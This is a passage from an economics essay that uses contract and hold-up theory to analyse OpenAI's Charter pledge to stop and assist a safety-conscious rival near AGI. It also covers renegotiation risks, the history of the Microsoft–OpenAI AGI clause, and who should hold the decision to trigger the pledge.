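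Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, proved a general version of this result. If the investment is cooperative and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, no contract improves on bargaining afterwards without one. The result also requires the parties to split the gains from renegotiation in fixed proportions, as in Nash's solution. Schmitz notes that if one party instead gets all of those gains, a contract can secure the right level of cooperative investment, provided that only one side invests. Buzard and Watson (2010), in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Hold Up*, add that the investor must receive a sufficiently small share of the direct benefit, and that the contract must force a particular trade instead of leaving one party a choice.

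This gives OpenAI a respectable defence for leaving the price open. Fixing the price would stop the pledger from racing for better terms, but it would also remove the pledger's reason to prepare. On the original figures a fixed price is still better, because the pledger wouldn't prepare anyway. If preparation cost 5 instead of 8, the two options would be close. With deferred terms, the pledger would spend 5 on preparing and 8 on racing, leaving the firms with 112 − 5 − 8 = 99 together. With a fixed price it would do neither, and they would have 100.

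Buzard and Watson show that the investment a contract can secure can depend heavily on who carries out the trade. In their example, each unit of investment costs 3.5 and adds 4 to the joint value, and the efficient amount is two units. With no contract, the investor would get only half of the 4, less than the 3.5 it spends, so it invests nothing. If the other party carries out the trade, a contract that lets that party choose whether to go ahead can secure both units. If the investor also carries out the trade, the contract they construct secures only half a unit, and no contract secures two. A pledge to help a rival is closer to this second, harder case, because the pledger would both prepare the help and deliver it.

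Other economists have avoided the result by giving the parties more time. In the contract Evans (2005) proposes in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, one party sets the terms and the other has an option to trade on them that never expires. If the parties can keep renegotiating indefinitely, and each responds to how the other has behaved, both can have reason to invest the right amount. Che and Sákovics, in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, find that under-investment need not occur if the parties are patient and can keep investing until they agree. A pledger could keep preparing during the talks, but developers who believe that AGI is two years away are unlikely to be patient.

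People also invest more than the theory predicts. In Hoppe and Schmitz's *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (2011), an experiment with 960 participants, a seller could spend 8 to raise a good's value to the buyer from 10 to 22. The cost and the gain match the 8 and 12 used here, but the buyer could name the price afterwards, so a purely self-interested seller could expect almost nothing back. Yao, Ye and colleagues summarized those results in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) and repeated the game with AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, told to maximize profit.

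| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at 15 or make a new offer | 67.2% | 0% |
| Buyer may buy at 15, with no new offers | 90.9% | 100% |

The theory predicts no investment in the first three rows, but some human sellers invested in all of them. They did so least often at the fixed price, partly because some pairs refused to sign. The rise in the third row is the hardest to explain, because a price of 15 that the buyer can ignore should affect the seller no more than having no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz explain it by arguing that a contract influences what people feel entitled to, even when it doesn't bind them. A price named in a pledge might have some of that effect on executives who had signed it. It would probably have much less effect if the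 firms had AI agents bargain for them with instructions to maximize profit.

### Other reasons to prepare

A developer may do much of this preparation for its own purposes. It needs clean legal title before it can list its shares, and staff with security clearances before it can do secret work for a government. If its ordinary business would justify 3 of the 8, the pledge only has to justify the other 5, and the pledger's share, which is 6, covers that.

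Regulators and industry bodies can lower the cost further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed on 29 September 2026. They committed to internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings to set safety standards. If those meetings produced common tests, a pledger would have compatible evaluations without having paid for them for a rival's benefit.

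Investing in portable assets is also easier to justify, because their owner can use them elsewhere if the deal falls through. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) models software developers who build on a platform and then bargain with its owner. The developers under-invest less as their bargaining power grows, but they still under-invest until they have all of it. Until then, being able to take their work elsewhere also protects their investment. The same should hold for a compute contract. Suppose that making the contract portable costs 8 and adds 12 to the value of cooperation, and that a pledger which has had to stop could sublet the chips for 6. The pledger's share rises by ½ × (12 + 6) = 9, which is more than the cost, so it goes ahead.

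None of this applies to work that suits only one rival's systems, but a pledger can't do much of that work in advance if it doesn't know which rival will lead.

### Counting on a rescue

The pledge could also make the leading rival less careful. Suppose this rival can spend 6 on safety work that would raise its own payoff from a race by 7. It would do the work if it expected to race. But if it expects the pledger's safety staff to arrive and do the same work, its own effort adds nothing to the value of cooperation and raises its share by only 3.5, so it skips the work. If the talks then collapse, outsiders face a more dangerous race than they would have without the pledge.

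OpenAI's requirement that the rival be "safety-conscious" counters the incentive to skip the work. A rival that skipped it would save 2.5 on balance but lose the 10 it gains from cooperation if OpenAI rejected it, so a one-in-four chance of rejection would be enough to deter it. This works only if the rival believes that OpenAI could tell whether it had done the work and would refuse to help if it hadn't. The Charter's vague wording makes both hard to believe.

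### Whether expected help calms the race

The most hopeful view is that developers will race less if losing is not a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this view some support. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Fernández Domingos and Han attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, but found no support for their prediction about different levels of risk. The participants were playing an idealised game, so the result is only weak evidence of how strongly a company would react.

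Help after the trigger raises the payoff from being behind, but if the two developers split the gains equally, it raises the payoff from being ahead by the same amount. For example, if the leader gets 60 and the pledger 20 without a deal, and they get 70 and 30 with one, being ahead is still worth 40 more than being behind. The terms would have to narrow that gap to reduce the incentive to race.

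In Gan's model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and the laboratory bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds. In the baseline, the laboratories spend 50% on research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a head start counted half as much towards the prize, they would spend 8% and the risk would fall to 49%. By the same equations, an agreement to share half the prize equally, whoever won, should weaken the incentive to hurry by about as much.

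These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Gan takes the 75% risk at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the value of a head start so that the laboratories choose to spend 50%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, rivalry for the prize explains less of the danger. Gan also assumes that each laboratory keeps its research spending at a constant share and that none can help another.

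One pledger stopping alone would have a limited effect if other rivals remained. When one of Gan's three laboratories nearly stops its research, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A rule that slowed all three to the same extent would cut the risk to 6%. With two laboratories from the outset instead of three, each would spend 11% and the risk would be 53%. That result may not carry over to a merger, because Gan's remaining laboratories have only their own chips, while OpenAI's promise would also give the leader the pledger's chips.

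*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms would hold back out of self-interest. In its model, danger arises when the more advanced firm moves past a safety threshold, the limit of what safety research can handle, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the risk is low, pace themselves if it is high, and may do either at levels in between. When they pace themselves, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the threshold and waits. This is almost the reverse of stop-and-assist, under which the firm behind stops.

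Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of a future race can give firms a reason to hold back now. A pledger that must stop racing gives up that threat, so a leader might become less cautious as the trigger approaches. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The model has two profit-seeking firms that cannot pay or help each other, so we cannot tell from it whether a good price for assistance would make up for the lost threat.

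Assistance could also bring AGI sooner. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism* warns that cooperation increases the total expected damage if it speeds up development and nobody charges the firms for the added danger. The example assumes that outsiders lose only 10 when the firms cooperate. This is plausible if the leader uses some of the help to take more care, but OpenAI's clause doesn't require the leader to slow down.

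## Whether the parties would rewrite the deal

OpenAI could repair its clause by adding a duty of care, so that the leader gets help only if it uses the time this gives it to make its system safer. Two firms could sign a detailed contract with this condition years ahead. But if both later prefer to do something else, they can cancel that contract and sign another.

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if, whatever happens, those with the power to change it will never all prefer to replace it. *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1992) defines this as a contract that the parties would not all gain by replacing at any stage. If the parties can pay each other money, the test is whether any other arrangement open to them would give a larger total to everyone whose consent is needed. If one would, they can share the extra so that all of them gain,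 and the agreement is not renegotiation-proof.

People sometimes confuse renegotiation with withdrawal, in which one party abandons a deal over the other's objections. OpenAI would be withdrawing if it deleted the clause from its Charter. Only the courts or the attorneys general could penalize it for that, though its reputation could also suffer.

A promise can also fail because it was never in the promiser's interest. In the numerical example, a pledger that has to stop for good gets $12.5 billion, but it would get $20 billion by racing. The agreement is still renegotiation-proof if the two firms can never make more than $100 billion together, because anything better for the pledger is worse for the leader. Conversely, two firms may have a contract that neither would walk out of alone, yet later agree to replace it. Court penalties for walking out do not prevent this. *Contract Renegotiation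 in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) points out that courts do not typically interfere when both parties agree to replace an old contract with a new one.

### When rewriting helps

If everyone affected takes part, rewriting a contract cannot hurt anyone from that point on, because anyone who would lose can refuse. Suppose the contract promises the leader chips, but when the trigger occurs, the leader has plenty of chips and too few safety researchers. Both firms gain by changing the contract, and so does the public. The power company and the mine would settle their ash problem the same way.

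Such changes are common in ordinary business. In the blog post *Renegotiation*, Klein (2011) discusses a paper by the economist Michael Roberts, who found that borrowers and banks rewrite their loans repeatedly. Klein suggests treating many financial contracts as starting points for later negotiation.

Expecting a deal to be rewritten can still do harm beforehand. Dewatripont and Maskin give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. Once they have studied, everyone would be happier if she cancelled the test, but if the pupils expect her to cancel it, they won't study.

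OpenAI's requirement that a rival be "safety-conscious" has the same weakness, because it deters carelessness only if rivals expect OpenAI to enforce it. Once a careless rival is close to AGI, refusing to help would leave each firm worse off by 10 and outsiders by 40, so even outsiders would want OpenAI to waive the requirement. Dewatripont and Maskin describe a similar problem for a lender that would like to discourage bad projects by refusing to refinance them, but does better by lending more once it has sunk money into one. The threat to refuse becomes believable if the lender has no more money to lend, because any new lender would know less about the project and be less likely to rescue it.

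They give two reasons why people come to want a different contract, which are new information and actions that cannot be undone. Both would apply after the trigger, because the firms would know much more about the technology and a pledger that had stopped might be unable to catch up.

Hart and Tirole (1987), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied a seller who gradually learns how much a buyer values a good. The seller would like to commit permanently to a high price. But a buyer who holds out looks less keen, which tempts the seller to lower the price, and keen buyers can exploit this by waiting. They found that if the parties can renegotiate a long-term contract, the best one is closely related to the outcome when the seller cannot commit at all. By analogy, a pledger that demands strict safety terms may face a leader that waits for it to relax them.

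### Agreements that matter to outsiders

Some contracts exist mainly to influence people who do not sign them. In *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont (1988) considers a firm that promises its workers high severance pay to keep a competitor out of its market. Because dismissals would be so expensive, the firm would keep its workers and maintain its output even after a competitor arrived, which makes entry look unprofitable. But if a competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers both gain by cancelling the severance terms and cutting output. If everyone knows the same facts, the competitor can foresee this, so the contract does not deter it.

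Fulghieri and Nagarajan (1992), in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, reach a similar result for two competing companies that borrow. Because creditors share the losses, debt makes a company's owners more willing to take risks. The company then produces more, which may push its competitor to produce less. Just before setting its output, however, each company does better by quietly buying back its debt. If all sides have the same information, the companies buy back all of it. If issuing debt costs anything, neither company borrows in the first place. The companies don't ask for the consent of customers, who would have gained from the extra output.

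A stop-and-assist pledge is also meant to affect people who do not sign it, in this case by protecting them. They cannot hold the two firms to the pledge, just as the competitor cannot hold the firm to its severance terms.

### A rushed merger

Suppose the pledger has stopped for good and the firms have agreed on careful assistance, which gives the leader 87.5 and the pledger 12.5. They then notice that they could make 110 together by merging their work fully and skipping most of the safety testing. Outsiders would lose 60 instead of 10. The firms would have 10 more to share, so each would gain 5.

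| Expected payoff, in billions of dollars (illustrative) | Both race on | Careful assistance | Rushed merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Pledger | 20 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| The two firms together | 80 | 100 | 110 |
| Outsiders | −50 | −10 | −60 |
| Society as a whole | 30 | 90 | 50 |

The switch raises the firms' total from 100 to 110 and lowers society's from 90 to 50. Careful assistance is therefore not renegotiation-proof when only the two firms must consent to a change. It would be if outsiders also had to consent, because they would want at least 50 in compensation and the firms would gain only 10.

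Society as a whole still does better than in a race, because the firms make 30 more. But outsiders, whom the pledge was supposed to protect, lose 10 more than if both firms had kept racing.

OpenAI's actual clause sets no standard of care for the leader, so the firms could go straight to the rushed merger without rewriting anything. If talks fail after the pledger has stopped, the leader expects 75 and the pledger nothing. Splitting the remaining 35 equally gives the leader 92.5 and the pledger 17.5, the same as if they had signed a careful agreement and then replaced it.

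This argument depends on four premises:

1. The two firms still earn more by rushing after they have stopped competing with each other.
2. Most of the harm from rushing falls on outsiders.
3. The firms can agree on new terms quickly and cheaply.
4. Nobody else has to consent.

### Whether rushing would still pay

Once the pledger has stopped, the leader has lost its main reason to hurry, but it would still lose money by waiting, because a system that earns nothing for a year is worth less today. At an interest rate of 10% a year, 110 a year from now is worth 100 today, so the figures fit a safety programme that delays the product by a year. If the programme takes three months, the firms gain only about 2.6 by rushing. They would gain more by rushing if a third developer were close behind, which seems likely while several companies have models of similar strength. This premise is therefore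 more plausible in a crowded industry than in a two-firm race.

### Who bears the harm

The firms gain 10 by rushing and outsiders lose an extra 50, so the firms would choose care if they had to bear more than 20 cents of each dollar outsiders lose. A liability law could make them bear that much if courts could trace the harm to the firms and the firms could afford to pay. The firms probably could not pay for the largest disasters.

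The most serious reply is that the firms' executives and engineers, and their families, would be among the victims. This hardly matters if the harm is mostly lost jobs or fraud, because their share of it is tiny. It matters much more if the harm is a chance that an accident kills a large part of humanity, because sharing that danger with billions of others does not make it any smaller for an engineer at the leading firm.

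The accident might destroy the firms as well. If the 110 leaves out this possibility, two purely selfish firms would refuse to rush when rushing added more than about a 9% chance of losing everything, since 91% of 110 is roughly 100. They therefore have some reason to be careful, but they would still accept an extra 8% risk of ruin, and a public that had a say would probably want far more care than that.

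Individuals may be more cautious than their companies. An executive whose shares would rise by $20 million might accept an extra 1% chance of dying, while an employee who stood to gain $50,000 probably would not. The employee's objection matters only if staff know about the plan and can slow it down, perhaps by leaving. People also have to believe the danger is real before they will give up money to avoid it, and the decision may rest with whoever is most optimistic.

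One sincere firm can be enough to prevent the switch. The earlier pledger counts each dollar outsiders lose as 25 cents of its own, so it treats their extra loss of 50 as a loss of 12.5. The firms gain only 10 by rushing, so the leader cannot pay the pledger enough to agree. The pledger's concern for outsiders lowers the price it gets for its help, but in this case it also protects the public.

### Whether the firms could agree

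Rivals may struggle to agree on anything, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over the testing deal Ehsan described. In theory, delay can also protect an agreement. In an example Rubinstein and Wolinsky use, a seller must spend 1.2 to make something before anyone knows whether the buyer will value it at 1 or 2. The buyer would accept a fixed price in both cases only if it were at most 1, which would not cover the seller's cost. Charging 0.9 if the buyer values it at 1 and 1.7 if the buyer values it at 2 would cover the cost on average.

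A contract can produce those two prices only by threatening to cancel the sale if somebody lies. If the parties can renegotiate instantly, they will never let a good sale fall through, so the threat isn't credible and the contract can set only a fixed price. If renegotiating takes time and the parties lose by waiting, the threat becomes credible again and the contract can produce both prices.

The same reasoning can protect careful assistance. If new talks stop the joint work, and each week of delay reduces its value by 1%, then ten weeks of talks would cancel out what the firms hoped to gain by rushing. However, the firms could keep working under the old agreement while they talked. They might not even need formal talks, since two managers who have worked together for months can agree in an afternoon to postpone a test.

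Secrecy is a more effective obstacle to rewriting the deal. Suppose rushing would earn the leader an extra 12 and the pledger would lose 2 in reputation, for a joint gain of 10, as before. But if the leader's model has a hidden flaw, the pledger would lose 30 instead of 2. The leader knows whether there is a flaw, while the pledger thinks the chance is one in two. The pledger therefore expects to lose 16, and since the leader will pay at most 12, it refuses even if the model is sound. With these figures, it refuses whenever it thinks the chance of a flaw is above about 36%.

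Dewatripont found that private information can preserve a commitment that would otherwise collapse, and Fulghieri and Nagarajan, following him, describe one way this can happen. A company in poor shape would overpay to buy back its debt if creditors mistook it for a healthy one, so it leaves some of the debt in place, and the remaining debt still works as a commitment.

Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (2009) describes a bargainer who wants to seem willing to reject a stingy offer. The bargainer signs a contract with a neutral third party under which accepting an offer costs more than rejecting it. If a stingy offer came, the bargainer would want to cancel the contract, but the third party, unable to see the offer, would suspect a trick to avoid paying and refuse. The other side therefore makes a generous offer. The same kind of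 contract fails in a second game, about coordinating on one of two outcomes, so hidden information does not always help.

This protection may not last in the AI case. The pledger would assist by sending its engineers to work at the leader, where they would learn about the flaw. Secrecy therefore becomes less of an obstacle to rewriting the deal the longer the two firms cooperate.

### Whether anyone else must consent

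If the firms needed a regulator's approval, the regulator could make care a condition, and the firms could not then drop it on their own. Nolan (2025) reported, for example, that OpenAI's restructuring had to satisfy both regulators and Microsoft. But a competition authority may look mainly at prices and choice, and a regulator that approved a merger might never learn that the firms had cut the testing from twelve weeks to two. Microsoft's power to block mergers would protect Microsoft rather than the public. Whether an independent body should hold a veto depends on who could be trusted with it.

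This is the easiest of the four premises for governments to change. Currently, nobody outside the firms clearly has both the power to stop a rushed merger and a reason to do so.

### Microsoft's rights and the arrival of AGI

The closest real case is a clause that tied Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology to the arrival of AGI. It began as a safeguard for the public, and the two companies agreed to replace it as AGI seemed to get closer.

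When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes that announcement and follows the deal's AGI clause through OpenAI's later statements. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), its board would decide when the company had built AGI, and the licence would not cover AGI. The exclusion was meant to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in heise online's *General artificial intelligence*.

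The Information later reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The executives did not expect what they were giving up to exist before their access ended in 2030.

In 2023 the companies agreed on a more exact definition but did not publish it. Under the version Willison quotes, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older test of outperforming people at most valuable work. Either way, profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, though someone would still have to judge what a system was "able" to earn. The new test also favoured Microsoft because the trigger looked a long way off. OpenAI was losing money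 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The clause still gave OpenAI some leverage. In October 2024 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives saw it as a way to get a better contract. According to OODA Loop, by 2025 they believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. The Decoder recalled that in a podcast that February, Nadella had dismissed a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

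Microsoft was probably more worried about its partner's board declaring AGI than about AGI itself, which would explain why a sceptic bargained hard to remove the clause. Even a company that thinks AGI is decades away has plenty to lose if its partner's board can announce it next year.

Microsoft had leverage of its own, because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. In June 2025, Microsoft was reportedly withholding that approval to get the clause removed, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The article also mentions rumours that OpenAI might take legal action over anti-competitive behaviour. A Reuters commentary, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, said the debate over AGI would almost inevitably become a contractual dispute.

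The companies instead settled in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its access to confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

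In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments would now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI 2026). Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was dead. The announcement does not mention the panel or the research methods, so a small part of the clause may have survived.

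| Agreement | What OpenAI got | What Microsoft got |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Support for its restructuring; freedom to buy computing power without giving Microsoft first refusal; more freedom to work with other companies | About 27% of the restructured company; rights to models built after AGI; an outside check on any declaration; freedom to pursue AGI itself; a promise to buy $250 billion more of its cloud services |
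| April 2026 | Freedom to sell all its products through any cloud company; a cap on its payments | Payments until 2030 even if AGI arrives first; no more revenue-share payments to OpenAI |

In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of those sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses.

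Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped paying early if AGI arrived soon, but might have had to pay for longer if it came late. The change to a fixed end date removed both possibilities. The sums were large enough to make certainty attractive. Citing Microsoft's annual filing, Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal* that the company recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026.

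In 2019 Microsoft gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the clause, because nobody expected it to matter soon. As AGI seemed to get closer, each company had more to lose from an unfavourable ruling on whether it had been achieved. They first handed the decision to outsiders, then replaced most of the clause with dates and sums of money. Firms with a detailed stop-and-assist contract might likewise replace a safety condition with a payment.

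The two companies bargained away a safeguard that was supposed to benefit humanity. Microsoft now has rights to OpenAI's models after AGI, and the only safety condition that OpenAI announced is the vague one about guardrails. The new terms also affected the wider race. The old contract reportedly barred Microsoft from building its own AGI until 2030. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft was developing its own frontier models by June 2026. Whether someone thinks this harms or helps outsiders will depend on whether they fear a race or a monopoly.

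The case is weak evidence on other points. It does not show that two firms can agree quickly, since at least a year passed between the first reports of bargaining over the clause and the October settlement. There is also no evidence that the changes harmed the public, and the original clause may never have been much of a safeguard, since the board that was to declare AGI belonged to a company with a financial stake in the answer. Microsoft and OpenAI were long-standing partners with a signed contract, unlike a pledger and a leader, who would be rivals without one. OpenAI's wish to restructure was a major reason for the October settlement, so we cannot tell whether the approach of AGI alone would have led to one. And a contingent clause that firms left unchanged would have received little press coverage, so we cannot infer from this case how often firms rewrite such clauses.

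## Who should hold the decision

If two firms cannot write the terms of a stop-and-assist deal in advance, they can still agree on who will decide later. OpenAI gave an investor part of that power about a year after it published the Charter.

### Microsoft's veto over mergers

In 2019, OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The top demand was to keep the stop-and-assist clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger, which he recalled as a betrayal of "eighty per cent of the charter."

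Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. They write that Altman denied the provision existed, and that Amodei read it aloud to him and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals, and the investigation drew on his notes, as Tech Brew points out. Court filings support his account of the provision, but not his account of the conversation. GeekWire found an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that described Microsoft's right to approve "Major Decisions", including any merger or dissolution. Such decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

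Amodei's 80% is probably too high an estimate of the legal damage. OpenAI could still have halted its training and lent its researchers to a rival without merging. Large investors also commonly ask for a veto over mergers, because otherwise a company could give away what they had paid for. But OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's permission to hand everything over to a rival.

Microsoft kept its approval rights until at least October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" but that its approval rights covered the restructuring. SoftBank had made a large investment conditional on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of the year, so Microsoft could have held up both the restructuring and the investment. Microsoft's bankers valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, far below the $353 billion estimated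 by OpenAI's bankers.

Microsoft has probably lost its veto, which belonged to investors in a partnership that OpenAI has since replaced with a corporation. Neither company has announced a new veto, and the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, to approve a sale. Microsoft could still hold an undisclosed right of consent.

In the numerical example, suppose an investor with such a veto would lose $25 billion if the pledger stopped, perhaps because the pledger would rent fewer of its computers. The two firms gain only $20 billion by cooperating, so they cannot compensate the investor, who blocks the deal. The three parties together would have lost $5 billion, but society as a whole would have gained $35 billion (60 − 25). Outsiders could cover the missing $5 billion out of the $40 billion they stand to gain, but they have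 no part in the negotiation.

A veto also matters when the investor has little to lose. If it would lose only 5, the three parties could share a surplus of 15. Under an equal split, the investor would receive 10, twice its loss, and the pledger would get 25 instead of 30. The pledger would then have less reason to admit that the trigger has arrived.

### What four theories recommend

Grossman, Hart and Moore would give control to the party whose investment matters most. In the earlier example, the pledger would not spend 8 on preparation that added 12 to the value of cooperation. But if it kept control of the tools it had prepared and could license them elsewhere for 8 should the talks fail, preparing would raise its share by ½ × (12 + 8) = 10. That is more than the 8 it would spend, so it would prepare.

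If the leader did not hold the decision, it would have less control and might invest less. By the time the pledge is triggered, the leader's work on the system probably matters more than anything the pledger prepares, which is an argument for letting the leader run the joint project. But Grossman, Hart and Moore assume that the two parties always bargain to the decision that is best for them jointly, so their theory is a poor guide to who should protect people outside the bargain.

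Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton dropped that assumption in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). In their model, an entrepreneur with a project but no money seeks funding from an investor who cares only about financial returns. The entrepreneur also enjoys running the company, a benefit that can't be paid out in cash. Later, someone has to decide whether to keep the company open or close it. An investor in control might close a company that is worth more open, and the entrepreneur would be too poor to pay the investor to keep it going. If the entrepreneur is in control, they might keep a hopeless company open, and an investor who expected this might refuse to fund it. In some cases the best contract makes control depend on a signal that a court can check, such as a missed debt payment.

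Venture capitalists use contracts of this kind. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), studied 213 investments in 119 companies. Investors often took full control if a company did badly, while founders kept or regained control as it did better.

Like the poor entrepreneur, outsiders in an AI race have a great deal to lose from a wrong decision and cannot pay to change it. This is a reason to let the pledger's management decide in ordinary times and to pass the decision to someone else when there is a signal that a rival is close.

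Suppose the leader is as likely to be close as not. If the pledger stops, society gains 60 if the leader is close and loses 30 if it is not, because customers then have one fewer competitor to choose from and get no benefit in return. If managers never stop, society gains nothing. If someone always stops the pledger, society gains ½ × (60 − 30) = 15 on average. If the pledger stops only when a signal that is right 80% of the time indicates that the leader is close, the average gain is ½ × (0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 30) = 21. If the signal is right less than two-thirds of the time, always stopping is better for society.

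The result also depends on how common the danger is. If the leader is close in only one case in five, always stopping lowers society's payoff by 12 on average, while stopping only on the 80% signal still raises it by 4.8. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have offered Microsoft a merger veto that lapsed on such a signal, which would still have protected Microsoft against ordinary bad deals.

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak made a different recommendation in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001). They studied projects such as schools, which benefit everyone who cares about them, including people who have quarrelled with the owner. They concluded that whoever values the project most should own it, even if another party's investment is more productive.

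To illustrate their reasoning, suppose a piece of safety work is worth 6 to a charity and 2 to a firm. If the two fall out, the work survives only if the side that did it is in control. The returns in the table follow from the same equal split as before.

| Who does the safety work | Its return if the charity has control | Its return if the firm has control |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | 6 | 4 |
| Firm | 4 | 2 |

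The charity and the firm both have more reason to do the work when the charity has control. The charity does because its work would then survive a quarrel. If the firm had control, its own work would survive a quarrel, but that would mostly benefit the charity and leave it with less need for an agreement, so the firm would have less reason to do the work.

Besley and Ghatak's result depends on it being hard to exclude anyone from the benefits. In *Control Rights in Complex Partnerships* (2011), Marco Francesconi and Abhinay Muthoo considered projects that also produce benefits the owner can keep, and concluded that if these are large, control should go to the main investor whatever the parties' values. An AGI system would produce both kinds of benefit, since everyone gains from avoiding a catastrophe but a company can easily keep the revenue. One way to apply both papers is to divide control.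 A body that cares about the public would decide whether the pledger must stop and how careful the leader must be, and the leader would run the engineering.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows too little to judge a proposal will usually approve what a better-informed subordinate recommends, provided their interests are reasonably close. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

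Suppose a trustee has the formal right to stop the pledger, the leader is in fact close, and the pledger's managers want to keep racing. If the trustee has a 10% chance of discovering on its own that the leader is close, society can expect to gain $6 billion of the possible $60 billion. Each further 10 percentage points adds $6 billion, which would pay for many investigators. Aghion and Tirole add that close supervision has a drawback, because subordinates who expect to be overruled stop looking for good ideas. Managers at an AI company might similarly stop gathering evidence about how close their rivals were.

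### How each holder could misuse the right

Each of five possible holders of the decision has something in its favour under these theories. The numbers in the table come from the running example, and the judgments come from applying the theories to the clause.

| Holder | Main argument for it | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pledger's management | Knows its own models and would prepare the help | Denies that a rival is close, because racing is worth 20 and stopping for good is worth 12.5 |
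| Leader | Does most of the work on the finished system | Declares the trigger early, because with the pledger gone it can expect 75 instead of 60 even without help |
| Investor | May refuse to fund the pledger without some control | Blocks a deal that benefits the public, or charges for its consent |
| Nonprofit or trustee | Can have a duty to the public and no shares | Approves whatever the managers recommend, or stops the pledger when the cost is too high |
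| Government | Represents outsiders and can enforce its decisions | Favours a developer that is politically useful, or takes the technology for itself |

The leader is the worst choice for declaring the trigger, since it gains from the pledger's exit whether or not it is close to AGI. The pledger's managers are biased against declaring it. They might also help the wrong rival, for example by choosing the one that promised them the best jobs.

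An investor's interests depend on what else it owns. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic while holding about 27% of OpenAI. It would lose less if OpenAI stopped in favour of Anthropic than in favour of Google, so it might press OpenAI to choose Anthropic even if Google were closer to AGI or more careful.

A trustee without shares avoids these conflicts but may ignore the firms' losses. If stopping would cost the firms 50 and save outsiders 40, a trustee who considered only outsiders would order the stop, and society would lose 10. In Besley and Ghatak's model this problem does not arise, because the firms could pay the caring party, here the trustee, to accept a better decision. Most people would call that payment a bribe if the trustee were supposed to protect the public.

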